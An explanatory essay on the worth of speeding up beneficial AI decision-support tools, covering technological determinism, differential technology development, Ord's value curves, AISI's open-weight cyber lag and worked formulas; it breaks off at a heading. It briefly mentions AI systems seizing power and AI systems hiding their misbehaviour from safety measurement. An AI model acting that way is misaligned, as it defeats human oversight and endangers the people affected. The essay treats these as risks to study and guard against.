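# What it is worth to bring a beneficial AI tool forward when someone else would have built it anyway

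## What is the claim, and what does it answer?

An augmentation tool is an AI system that makes people better at their own thinking or work without replacing them, such as a program that helps a novelist tidy a paragraph. Decision-support tools are the augmentation tools that support people's judgement by helping them forecast, check facts, compare options and negotiate. One example is a program that estimates, for a minister, how likely a ceasefire is to hold.

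An AI forecaster answers questions about the future with probabilities. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is most interested in forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects (*AI Tools for Existential Security*, 2025). These would give people time to prepare, and rivals who trusted the same forecaster might come to expect the same things. An AI fact-checker rates the truthfulness of claims or of other AI systems, so that people know what they can rely on.

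Negotiation aids already exist in early form. Google DeepMind built one, the Habermas Machine, which summarises what the members of a group think about a policy question and then drafts a statement they can all sign. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at the company, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that its drafts were better than those of people the researchers had hired for the same job, though this is the company's own result. Dafoe also sketched a more ambitious design, in which each side puts an AI delegate into a sealed box that releases only a proposed deal or a message that there is none. Neither side would then have to hold back for fear of revealing private information, and that caution is a large part of what makes bargaining slow.

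Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. People who expect it often think that governments, companies and voters will face unusually consequential decisions around that time, so better judgement would be very valuable. This view leads to the claim that if a good decision-support tool is in use some months before transformative AI arrives, those months may be valuable even though another team would have built the same tool soon afterwards.

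### The doubt

The last clause responds to a common objection to small AI projects. The argument is that large companies have thousands of engineers and release better models every few months, so whatever a team of five builds on top of those models, somebody else will build too, and a year later the world will look the same as if the team had built nothing. On this view, the team's work is a replaceable contribution, meaning work whose result others would have produced later if the contributor had not.

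John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the objection in his essay *Leading The Parade*. The person marching in front of a band with a baton seems to lead it, but Wentworth expects that if that person wandered off down a side street, the band would hesitate and then carry on along the route. He argues that much apparent achievement is like this, perhaps including most achievement in science. For example, Newton invented calculus, but Leibniz invented it independently at around the same time, so the world would have had calculus without Newton.

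Wentworth looks for two signs that someone else would soon have made a discovery anyway: others made it earlier or at the same time, or it came very soon after some prerequisite, such as a new instrument or a new body of data. Claude Shannon's theory of information, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry, shows neither sign. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid its foundations some twenty years before, and nobody got much further in the meantime, although the work wasn't waiting for a new tool or a new demand. Wentworth concludes that without Shannon, others would probably have taken decades to find the core ideas.

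Wentworth's evidence is limited. Two people invented calculus independently, which shows that losing either one would have changed little, but not what would have happened without both. He thinks it would be surprising if no third person had been close, but perhaps only a handful of people in seventeenth-century Europe could have done it. In Shannon's case, he can measure only the gap before the discovery, and he uses it to guess at the gap afterwards, which nobody can observe. He acknowledges how little anyone knows about this. He would like somebody to take a long list of discoveries and estimate, to the nearest order of magnitude, how long each would have waited without its discoverer, but he has never seen it done. When he asked GPT-4 to do it, it judged nearly every discovery replaceable and gave much the same generic argument each time.

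The comparison is still uncomfortable for the small AI builder. When a new model makes a new kind of tool possible, many teams notice within weeks, which matches Wentworth's second sign almost exactly.

Technological determinism extends the doubt from individuals to whole societies. Scholars use the label for several views, often as an insult. The one that matters here holds that the content and order of inventions are largely outside anyone's control. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology develops along a single path, on which the steam-mill follows the hand-mill and hydroelectric and nuclear power come later. As evidence, he argued that inventors often hit on the same thing at once, that technology advances in small steps, and that informed people can predict its general direction decades ahead. He explained these patterns by two constraints: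 a society can build only what its existing knowledge allows and what its industries can make. James Watt, for example, needed both the theory of steam and someone who could cast a large iron cylinder accurately enough to fit a piston. Heilbroner did not claim to have proved his case, only to have made it plausible enough to justify further research. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) made the bolder claim that if history were replayed, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

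The sharpest recent version of the claim comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working independently on different continents, found the same process for smelting aluminium in the same year, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They also expect tools that assist people to be a passing stage on the way to full automation. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. On this view, the small builder's tool would come anyway and would not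 matter for long.

The essay comes from people who sell automation and ends with a job advertisement, so a reader may discount it somewhat. Dafoe has less of a stake in the conclusion, and he supplies a mechanism, which the others mostly lack. A new technology creates new options, and military and economic competition push people to take them. His main case is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for about two hundred years, until the arrival of American steamships with cannon in 1853 ended that policy. Competition pushes hardest, though, where a technology gives its owner a quick advantage over rivals, as a negotiation aid that wins better terms for its user would. A fact-checker whose benefits spread thinly over the whole public gives its owner much less of an advantage, so the argument from competition gives less reason to think that someone will soon build it.

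Not everyone accepts the premise. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and thinks people can deliberately put some technologies ahead of others. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard the prominent disputes about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about technological change more than factual ones. If so, an experiment is unlikely to settle them, and an argument for small projects is stronger if it doesn't depend on winning that dispute.

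### Whether and when

Even if someone else would have built the tool anyway, the reply can still hold, because it is about when the tool arrives, not whether it does. Heilbroner explicitly denied that anyone could write a timetable of future discoveries. Barnett and colleagues say that opposition can delay a technology, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. They argue for haste partly because earlier cures would extend the lives of billions of people now living, which makes sense only if dates matter. In Dafoe's example of Japan, competition eventually forced the outcome, but about eight generations lived differently before it did.

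A tool's default date is the date it would have come into use without the extra effort, and the speed-up is how much earlier the effort brings it into use. (The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a shift an "advancement" and keeps "speed-up" for a change in the rate of progress.) Suppose a forecasting tool would by default come into use in June 2029, and a small team gets it into use in December 2028. The world ends up with the tool either way, but the team gives people six extra months with it, along with anything lasting they do with it in those months.

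Wentworth reaches nearly the same conclusion. Near the end of his examples, he writes that the real question is "how many years would the discovery have been delayed?" This puts Newton and Shannon on one scale, running from a short delay to decades, and "would have happened anyway" leaves open how long the delay would have been. He adds that a discovery made ten years early may be close to the best that anyone has managed. He does not ask what happened during the years gained, and for most discoveries it hardly matters. A few extra months of calculus in the 1670s probably changed little. The reply depends on there being some periods when a few months change a lot.

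Dafoe's example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI developed it, and Dafoe supposes that without them the market would have demanded something similar, perhaps two years later. He offers this as a reason to doubt the value of safety work, since companies would eventually have paid for it. But if his guess is right, a small group brought the method forward by about two years, which is a sizeable speed-up. The method also made AI products more useful, which not everyone in that group would have wanted to speed up.

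A strict determinist can still object to part of the reply. Bringing a tool forward can have use value, which comes from each extra month in which people use it, and ordering value, which comes from having it in place before a particular danger or decision that it would otherwise have followed. If the order of inventions cannot change, no effort can move a tool ahead of a dangerous technology, and only use value is left. But Heilbroner's sequence consists of stages that depend on one another, and it runs over centuries. A fact-checker and a system that mass-produces false news articles, for example, both rest on the same underlying language models and neither needs the other, so his sequence does not determine which comes first.

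Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could in principle have had ready before the car. He calls the general idea very important but gives two reasons to doubt that people can act on it. First, someone has to see that two paths are open before the market has settled on one. This is hard, and companies pay well for that kind of insight. Second, they have to foresee where each path leads, which is also hard. This foresight matters less for a tool whose benefit comes in its first months of use than for an attempt to redirect a whole branch of technology.

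### The argument in steps

Written out, the reply has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The tool would come anyway, by its default date.
2. An effort can bring it into use some time before that date.
3. That time falls, at least in part, in the critical period (or "window"): the stretch of time in which having the tool can change how the arrival of transformative AI turns out.
4. During that time the people who need the tool use it, and it helps them.
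5. Therefore the effort has value.

Premise 1 concedes to the doubter that someone else would have built the tool. If that is false, the effort is worth more. But premise 1 is in tension with premise 2, because the more people there are close behind the leader, the sooner the tool would arrive anyway and the less time there is to gain. In the tight case Dafoe describes, a breakthrough in AI cannot come before computing power is cheap enough, and it is unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student can afford to stumble on it. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They mean this to show how quickly invention follows opportunity, but two years is a long time if months matter. GPT-4 is also a single, very expensive case, so it is weak evidence of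 how much time five people could gain. Premise 2 depends on how much time a small effort can gain and how long the lead lasts.

Premise 3 is the hardest to check in advance, because forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades, and the expected dates of the critical period depend on them. How much of the gain remains if the builder has misjudged the period? We first need to know whether months inside such a period are valuable enough for the argument to hold, and past emergencies offer some evidence on that.

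Heilbroner's distinction between the discovery of a machine and its application is relevant to the fourth premise. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, and no steam-mill followed for many centuries. AI tools spread faster than that, but there is still an adoption lag, the time between a tool working and the people who need it relying on it. A team that finishes six months early and then waits a year for its first serious user may have gained nothing, if the slow part was persuading people and a rival's later tool would have reached them just as soon. The value of finishing early therefore depends on whether the right people would use the tool in time and whether it would help them.

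The step from the premises to the conclusion needs its own defence. It has to explain how a few months can matter and estimate how much they matter, since something that "has value" may have very little. It also needs a condition missing from the four premises, that the effort does not bring forward something worse along with the tool. Forethought otherwise favours such efforts, because even a small speed-up might put a protective capability ahead of a dangerous one, but it warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power. Bringing a tool of that kind forward would be harmful.

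## How can a few months matter if the tool would have come anyway?

In the earlier example, a team gets a forecasting tool into use in December 2028 instead of June 2029. Those six months can matter because people make better decisions with the tool, because it is in place before a danger arises, or because its early use produces something that stays useful long after June, such as a record of accurate forecasts.

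Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's case for such tools in March 2025, draw on all three possibilities. Their concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some other disaster from which humanity could never recover. They sort the most promising tools into three clusters:

- Epistemic tools help people find out what is true. Besides forecasting and fact-checking, this cluster includes help with philosophy, which might save people from moral errors that they would not notice by themselves.
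- Coordination tools help people with different interests to reach agreements and keep them. An AI arms inspector, for instance, could check that a rival state was keeping a treaty without leaking whatever else it saw on the site.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with one particular danger. Examples are systems that stop people from synthesising pandemic viruses, or that protect powerful AI models from theft.

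Most decision-support tools belong to the first two clusters. The risk-targeted cluster is broader because it also includes systems that would do AI safety research in place of people.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to supply most valuable tools soon after they become feasible, and they find it hard to imagine anyone moving an important tool forward by decades. But they think months still matter, because AI is progressing so fast that capabilities can change a lot in a short time, and because speeding up a tool slightly may change whether a danger or its remedy arrives first.

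### Extra months of use

A few extra months with a tool matter because of the decisions people make in that time. Suppose a team's early start makes a forecasting tool available by March 2029, and that it would otherwise have arrived by September. The tool can then affect the terms of a treaty that two governments settle in March, but the early start adds nothing if they settle it in September. Few decisions this important come up in an ordinary half-year, so the months gained need to fall in the critical period.

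In a podcast conversation about the Forethought piece, Vaintrob imagined negotiators who rely on AI tools to draft treaties, with the next improvement due in a month. At a time of rapid progress, that improvement could be large, and negotiators who got it a month early might reach a better treaty. She applied the same reasoning to work that is sure to become obsolete. A developer might build an unusually good forecaster on one generation of AI models, and the next generation might outdo it with no special effort. People would still have had better forecasts in the meantime, and the work could have been worth doing if they faced serious decisions then.

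Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) gives some idea of the possible stakes. He thinks most of the risk of AI systems seizing power comes from avoidable mistakes, because hardly anyone powerful wants this to happen but many of them underestimate the danger. His estimate of the probability would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and it concerns the beliefs of everyone whose decisions matter over the whole period. One tool that arrives some months early could supply only a small part of that improvement.

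The claim about capability is easier to make concrete. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. A tool that keeps up with the best models can then handle tasks longer than those of a tool running three months behind by a factor of 2 to the power of 3/4, or about 1.7. When the up-to-date tool can manage ten hours of work, the other can manage about six. The result depends heavily on the pace. An older estimate for cyber tasks, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, was a doubling roughly every eight months, and at that rate the same three months would be worth a factor of only 1.3. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

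Task length is an imperfect guide to usefulness, since a forecaster that can carry out a longer analysis will not necessarily forecast 1.7 times as well. The calculation also assumes that the default tool would trail the best models the whole time, as tools do when nobody promptly rebuilds them for each new model. In 2025, Vaintrob thought such delays were common, and that models often had an ability for at least months before anyone turned it into something people could use. She attributed this to how few people were building AI applications compared with the number of opportunities. The lag may have shrunk since then, as more money and talent have come in.

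Fast progress also shortens a lead, because the next model makes the early tool obsolete sooner. So the conditions that make each month of lead more valuable may also leave a small team with fewer of them.

### Getting the order right

The benefit of using a tool sooner builds up month by month, but the benefit of having it before a threat arrives can depend on a single week. If someone releases a new virus a week after a health agency gains the ability to detect it, the agency may contain the outbreak. If the agency gains that ability a month after the release, it may be of little help, however good the tool is.

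The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He accepts that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because many independent powers could develop it and nobody can watch them all. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for some technologies, such as the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but for others, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. People can still influence how fast different technologies develop and, potentially, the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommends holding back dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors ahead of biological weapons.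 He also thinks some technologies are worth promoting because they help against a wide range of threats, including the augmentation of human intelligence. An AI tool that improves people's judgement fits that description.

Bostrom decides which of two technologies should come first by looking at how much each would help with the dangers of the other. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could shorten the time between the first self-copying robots and an adequate defence against them. Having the robots first would do little to make superintelligence safer. So he concluded in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable, which many people who now worry about AI would dispute. People who agree that the order matters still have to work out which order is safer.

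Two decades later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea as a principle for governments, funders and companies. Their precedent is climate policy, where governments have tried to bring forward low-emission technologies so that these replace dirtier ones. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Anders Sandberg, who worked on that paper, gives examples of each in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*:

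| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | changes the risky technology itself | locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon |
| Defensive technology | reduces the harm and leaves the risky technology as it is | airbags in cars |
| Substitute technology | does the same job with less risk | clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea and reaches the same cautious conclusion.

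Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, people could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Order also matters for encryption today. Quantum computers, once they are powerful enough, will be able to break nearly all the codes now in use. Cryptographers are trying to get resistant codes into service before then, because the codes will be far more useful if they are already in place.

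Decision-support tools fit the principle less neatly than vaccines or codes do. Sandberg adopts three conditions under which a technological fix for a social problem tends to work: it acts directly on the cause, people can judge its effects by uncontroversial standards, and it builds on an existing technical core. An AI forecaster does well on the last two, since anyone can score its forecasts against events and existing language models provide the core. But it doesn't act directly on a danger the way a vaccine acts on a virus, because someone such as a minister has to believe the forecast and act on it. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well when effects pass through several steps. Unlike a vaccine, though, a forecaster may help with dangers that nobody has yet identified.

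Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, apply this reasoning to whether it would be good for AI systems to take over AI research and so speed it up. In one of their examples, AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but AI forecasts might also predict when and how such attackers would act. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons expertise, faster research would leave the world with stronger defences at each level of danger. They also worry that automated research might improve capability faster than safety, because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. They propose that companies track the two rates separately, for example by surveying staff in safety teams and elsewhere on how much AI speeds up their work.

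When a weapon arrives before the defence against it, the world may still be stable for a while if an attack would ruin the attacker too. Chan and colleagues note that some scholars credit the spread of nuclear weapons with keeping the peace, because each side fears retaliation, though others dispute this. Such deterrence offers little protection against terrorists who don't mind dying, or against accidents.

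Chan and colleagues also point out that people and institutions may not speed up along with AI. If a ministry needs a year to work out how to respond to a new capability, getting a helpful tool three months earlier gains it a quarter of that time, whether AI capability doubles every four months or every eight. A month is therefore worth much the same to slow institutions at any pace of progress, and if faster progress brings the danger closer, they have fewer months to prepare.

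### A measured head start

Most claims about order are guesses about technologies that do not exist yet. Cyber security is an exception, because testers can measure how long one group has a capability before another group gets it. Closed AI models run on their developers' own computers, where the developers can watch for misuse and ban offenders. Anybody can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and the developer can never withdraw it. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, attackers gain the same capability without the restrictions.

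In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months for the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. On the main network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. AISI had measured a wider gap,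 six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI calls the gap a preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The gap is a rough upper limit on their head start, since some attackers will trick or steal their way into a closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight one. Suppose defenders normally need five months to turn a new closed model into a working tool that finds and repairs weaknesses in their own systems. With a gap of four to seven months, they get at most two months of protection before attackers catch up, and possibly none. If a team cuts the five months to two, defenders get between two and five months of protection. The three months saved may determine whether defenders have a working tool before attackers catch up.

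The order of events matters in an unusual way when the same capability is both the danger and the remedy. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, so the outcome depends on whether defenders have used it before attackers get it.

AISI tested only cyber skills and says that the gap in other capabilities can't be inferred from the result. Its simulated networks had no defenders, and it did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. AISI also doesn't claim that the gap will hold. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and the comparison can't show whether open-weight models will match them on the same schedule. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that they did not do so immediately. According to The Decoder's *Kimi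 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. The difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, but the head start may well have grown again.

### What can outlast the lead

Bringing a tool forward lets people use it in the months before it would have arrived anyway, and some of the effects may last beyond that date. The simplest example is a track record. An AI forecaster that starts in December 2028 can show in December 2029 how its first one-year forecasts turned out, but one that starts in June 2029 cannot do so until June 2030, however much computing power it has. Finnveden therefore counts an early start on a track record as a benefit, since it helps people judge later whether to trust such systems.

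As a partial substitute, developers can ask a model about past events more recent than its training data and score the answers immediately. But Finnveden reports that this is surprisingly hard to do well, because the model needs news articles to work from, and websites often update old articles in ways that reveal what happened next.

He offers several other reasons why the early history of such tools may shape what follows. One is a feedback loop. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but if their tools for judging are poor, they can't tell which new method is better and may stay with a bad one. Good tools would make it easier to recognise better ones. Another reason is that people may be more willing to adopt a tool before they know its conclusions. Two political parties might agree today to consult an AI forecaster on the effects of a tax, since each expects the forecaster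 to agree with it. Once the forecaster has contradicted one of them, that party has a motive to reject the whole method. If this is right, there is only a short time to make such agreements before the first unwelcome forecasts arrive.

The date each user gets a tool can also matter. Finnveden thinks it could be essential that AI companies, governments and opposition parties get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. A small team might therefore do some good by getting a tool to an opposition party six months sooner, even if it did nothing to speed up the underlying technology.

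Sandberg describes similar effects for technology in general. An early arrival attracts investment that later rivals lack, shapes public attitudes, sets technical standards, and gathers users who attract more users. Regulators may write their rules around it. He adds that safety measures often work badly when engineers add them late. For example, the American military was slow to install locks on its nuclear weapons when ordered to, partly out of resentment, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

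Finnveden calls his case for lasting effects plausible but less solid than his case that good judgement matters. He can imagine AI companies working steadily on forecasting and sharing the results, and he can also imagine them devoting their systems almost entirely to technical research, but he admits that this may only reflect his ignorance of which will happen. The historical effects that Sandberg lists mostly concern products that held a market for years, so a lead of three months may be too short to set a standard.

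Finnveden also expects many early gains to be temporary. He thinks it is fairly easy to make AI systems better at forecasting in the short run, but that much of this work will no longer matter after a couple of years. This is partly because methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human expertise, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson, and partly because large companies will solve many of the same problems with more money. He sees some value in temporary gains, since the team learns skills it can apply to later models, and an impressive early tool may persuade companies and governments to invest. He is unsure whether it would persuade them, because people may judge AI mainly by how clever the latest general model seems.

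### Ways to bring the date forward

A small team is better placed to hasten a good tool than to stop a bad one. Forethought points out that delay often needs wide agreement, while anyone can speed something up alone. Sandberg adds that if several funders consider a useful project and most of them wrongly turn it down, one who judges it correctly is enough. (One funder who misjudges is also enough to hasten a harmful project.)

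Forethought's ways of speeding up a tool follow the steps by which a general AI model becomes a tool in daily use. The first step is collecting data. To improve advice on decisions, a team might collect examples of mistakes people have made. To automate research in some field, it might persuade researchers to share the working notes they usually throw away. A team can also write a test that scores AI systems on the task. Tests let developers train a system automatically, as Google DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo, which could improve by playing against itself because a game has a clear score. Tests also give developers a target to compete for. A good test of negotiating skill might therefore lead engineers at large companies to work on the problem, when a team of five could not afford to hire them. Sometimes a prize for the best test will do more than collecting the data directly.

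Scaffolding, the prompts and software around a model, can raise its performance on a task without retraining. Finnveden's warning applies most strongly here, since the next model often makes such work unnecessary. Forethought accepts this but thinks the work can still be worthwhile if the gain comes during the critical period, or if the improved system produces data that helps train its successors. Finnveden would prefer projects that become more useful as computing power grows, such as a system that writes thousands of forecasting questions and checks the answers against the news.

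A third way is to influence where computing power goes. As AI systems do more of the research, progress in each field will depend more on how much computing power it gets. A small group can't buy much, but it may be able to convince the people who run AI companies or governments that forecasting or safety research deserves a share. This takes time. Vaintrob named building this kind of support and changing slow institutions as things people might one day regret not having started sooner.

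The last way to bring a tool forward has little to do with AI. A tool may already work and still go unused because its interface is bad, officials can't legally put confidential papers into it, or nobody trusts the supplier. A better interface, a privacy system or a good reputation can then get it into use sooner than any improvement to the model could.

Which of these to choose depends on what is holding the tool back and when people will need it. A new test may take a year or more to change what developers build, so it suits a critical period some years away. If people will need the tool in six months, it makes more sense to adapt an existing model and get it to the people who will make the decisions.

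## How do you put a number on a speed-up?

Suppose a funder is choosing between two proposals, one for a test of negotiating skill and one for adapting an existing forecaster to a ministry's needs. The funder needs to estimate how many months each would gain, how likely those months are to fall when the tool matters, and how much good the tool would do then. Nobody knows any of these quantities well, but writing them down separately still helps, because people can argue about one guess at a time and some guesses are much shakier than others.

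### The area between two curves

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future of humanity as a curve over time, whose height at any moment is the value per year of what is happening then. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. An action that changes the future produces a second curve, and the action is worth the area between the two, counted as negative wherever the new curve is lower. Ord leaves open what counts as value. It could be happiness minus suffering, and it could include knowledge or art, but it must be possible to add it up and assign it to particular dates. He doesn't discount for time, so a good year counts the same in 2030 as in 3030.

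The same picture works for a single tool. Suppose a tool does 10 units of good per month of use and would by default come into use at the end of month 24. Its default curve is zero until then and 10 afterwards. If a team gets the tool into use at the end of month 21, the new curve rises three months sooner, and the two curves coincide from the end of month 24. The area between them is a rectangle three months wide and 10 units high, so the effort is worth 30 units. The team earns no credit for month 25 or any later month, even if everyone is still using its version, because people would have had an equally good tool by then anyway.

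Ord's general formula for a temporary shift of this kind is

δV ≈ (vₑ − v₀) × δt

where δV is the value gained, δt is the length of the shift, v₀ is the height of the curve at the start, and vₑ is its height when the lead ends. A shifted curve skips the first stretch of the default course, which was worth about v₀ × δt. In exchange it spends an extra stretch at the height reached by the end, worth about vₑ × δt. Everything in between is the same area moved sideways. For the tool, v₀ is 0, vₑ is 10 and δt is 3, which gives 30 again. (If the shift also brings forward the end of humanity, the sum comes out differently and can be negative.)

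The formula also shows when arriving early is worth nothing. Ord argues that a shift helps by creating more value, and that moving a fixed amount of value to an earlier date leaves the total unchanged. Finishing a one-time transcription of an archive three months early adds nothing unless somebody needs the archive in those months.

Ord uses "advancement" for a change that makes every later milestone arrive earlier by a fixed amount, say a year, and "speed-up" for one that compresses the timeline, so that the lead keeps growing. A society that does in 100 years what would have taken it 101 is a year ahead after a century and ten years ahead after a thousand. Ord doubts that many apparent speed-ups are real ones, because if someone else would have caused the same acceleration later, causing it now only brings it forward. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so he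 thinks its first inventors probably produced an advancement. By the same reasoning, a team that gets a tool into use early, when someone else would have built it later, produces a temporary advancement, though Forethought and most other people would call it a speed-up.

Ord's approximation is accurate when value changes slowly. If the height of the curve changes by less than 5% a year, the formula's two pieces are right to within 5% for shifts of up to a year. AI tools can improve much faster than that. Ord notes that an advancement on an exponentially growing curve makes every later moment better by the same proportion. For a fast-improving tool, comparing the two curves month by month is safer than relying on the heights at the two ends.

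### Use value

The rectangle treats all three extra months as equally good. But nobody knows exactly when the critical period will be, so each extra month should count in proportion to the probability that the window is open during it:

U = u × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ)

U is the use value, u is the value of one month of use while the window is open, s is the number of months gained, and p₁ to pₛ are the probabilities that the window is open in each of those months. The sum in brackets is the expected number of extra months that fall inside the window.

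In an invented example, the extra months are months 22, 23 and 24, and the chance that the window is open is 40%, 50% and 60% respectively. These chances add up to 1.5, so the three months are worth 1.5 months of use in the window. To compare this with anything else, we need a unit for u, the value of a month of use in the window. If such a month lowers the chance that a government makes some grave error, such as deploying an AI system it can't control, by 0.05 percentage points, the use value is 0.075 percentage points. This counts good done outside the window as zero, which slightly undervalues tools that are useful at any time, but that good can be added as a separate term.

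### Ordering value

For ordering value, let D be the default date, s the speed-up, and E the date of the critical event, which might be the release of a virus or the signing of a treaty. If E comes before D − s, the tool arrives too late even with the effort. If E comes after D, the tool would have been ready anyway. The effort changes the outcome only if E falls between D − s and D, so the ordering value is

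O = P(0 < D − E ≤ s) × b

where P(…) is the probability that the condition in the brackets holds, and b is how much the tool improves the outcome if it is in place in time. For a small s this is roughly

O ≈ s × f(D) × b

where f(D) is the probability density of E at the default date, meaning the chance per month that the event happens around then. The same number of months is therefore worth more if the default date lies where the event is most likely.

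Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is month 24, s is 3 months, and E is equally likely to fall anywhere from month 12 to month 36. The effort makes the tool arrive before the event instead of after it only if the event falls within a particular three months out of 24, a chance of 3/24, or 12.5%. If the tool cuts the chance of a grave error at that event from 10% to 8%, then b is 2 percentage points. The gain is 12.5% of that, or 0.25 percentage points, which is a 1 in 400 chance of preventing the error.

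The short formula overstates the chance of flipping the order when the speed-up is long. For an 18-month speed-up, it gives 75%. But the event cannot come before month 12, so the true chance is 12/24, or 50%. In this example, no speed-up can gain more than 1 percentage point, because half the time the default tool would have been ready before the event anyway.

The nearest published precedent is *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which models how quickly charitable funders should spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do most of the thinking people do. For every possible date, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well given how prepared people are at that date, and it adds up the results. The ordering formula is the special case in which a single tool is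 the only thing that affects preparedness. Suppose the chance of avoiding the error is 90% without the tool and 92% with it. The chance rises at D by default and at D − s with the effort. Subtracting one total from the other cancels every date outside those s months, which leaves the probability that the event falls within them, times 2 percentage points.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. A tool would therefore raise that chance most when society is about half ready, and little when the situation is hopeless or already safe. A constant b does not capture this variation.

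Ord's chapter and this model are the published parts of the calculation. The monthly weights in the use formula and all the numbers in the example are plain arithmetic with no source.

### Three corrections

The gain of 0.25 points depends on three optimistic assumptions: that the effort works, that people start using the tool as soon as it is ready, and that the lead holds.

An effort to bring a tool forward may gain no time, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives several ways this can happen. The market may already have taken the best opportunities, or an altruistic project may displace work that a company would have paid for. Cheap automation may let anyone copy the result a little later. Or the underlying technology may change so much that the work no longer applies, as happened to older translation software when deep learning arrived. Suppose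 the effort has a 60% chance of gaining no time and a 40% chance of gaining the full three months. The expected gain is then 1.2 months, and the ordering value falls from 0.25 to 0.10 points. Because the short formula is proportional to s, anyone with a range of guesses about the time gained can use the average.

Adoption lag comes next, because D and s refer to the dates when people use the tool. An early tool may spread more slowly than a later one, because officials have heard less about it or because the rules for approving such software do not exist yet. If slower adoption shortens the three-month speed-up by one month, s is 2 and the gain falls to about 0.067 points. If the ministry wouldn't have approved any such tool before month 24, the gain is zero.

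Finally, a lead can close as others catch up. This matters when the first usable version of a tool is too weak for the critical event, and the version that counts comes later. Ord handles fading effects with a decay curve that starts at 1 and falls over time. He doesn't say how fast it should fall. The simplest choice is to let the lead halve at regular intervals:

lead after t months = s₀ × ½^(t/h)

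where s₀ is the lead at the start and h is the time it takes to halve. A lead of 6 months that halves every 6 months is 3 months after half a year and 1.5 months after a year.

In the worked example, suppose the team has a first version in month 12, two months ahead, and the version good enough for the critical event would by default come into use in month 24. The lead halves every six months, so half a month of it is left by then. The expected ordering value is 0.4 × (0.5/24) × 2, or about 0.017 percentage points, which is one chance in 6,000. Together, the three corrections have reduced the first answer to a fifteenth of its size.

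A shrinking lead reduces use value less than ordering value. Use value builds up over the whole year, so it depends on the average lead, whereas ordering value depends on how much of the lead is left when the critical version is due. Over that first year, a lead that starts at 6 months averages about 3.2 months, although only 1.5 are left at the end. Forethought points out that the market may take a year or two to catch up, in which case the halving time would be longer than six months. Leads should last longer still where companies have little reason to compete, or where the work needs human participants or slow biological experiments.

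### Which guesses matter most

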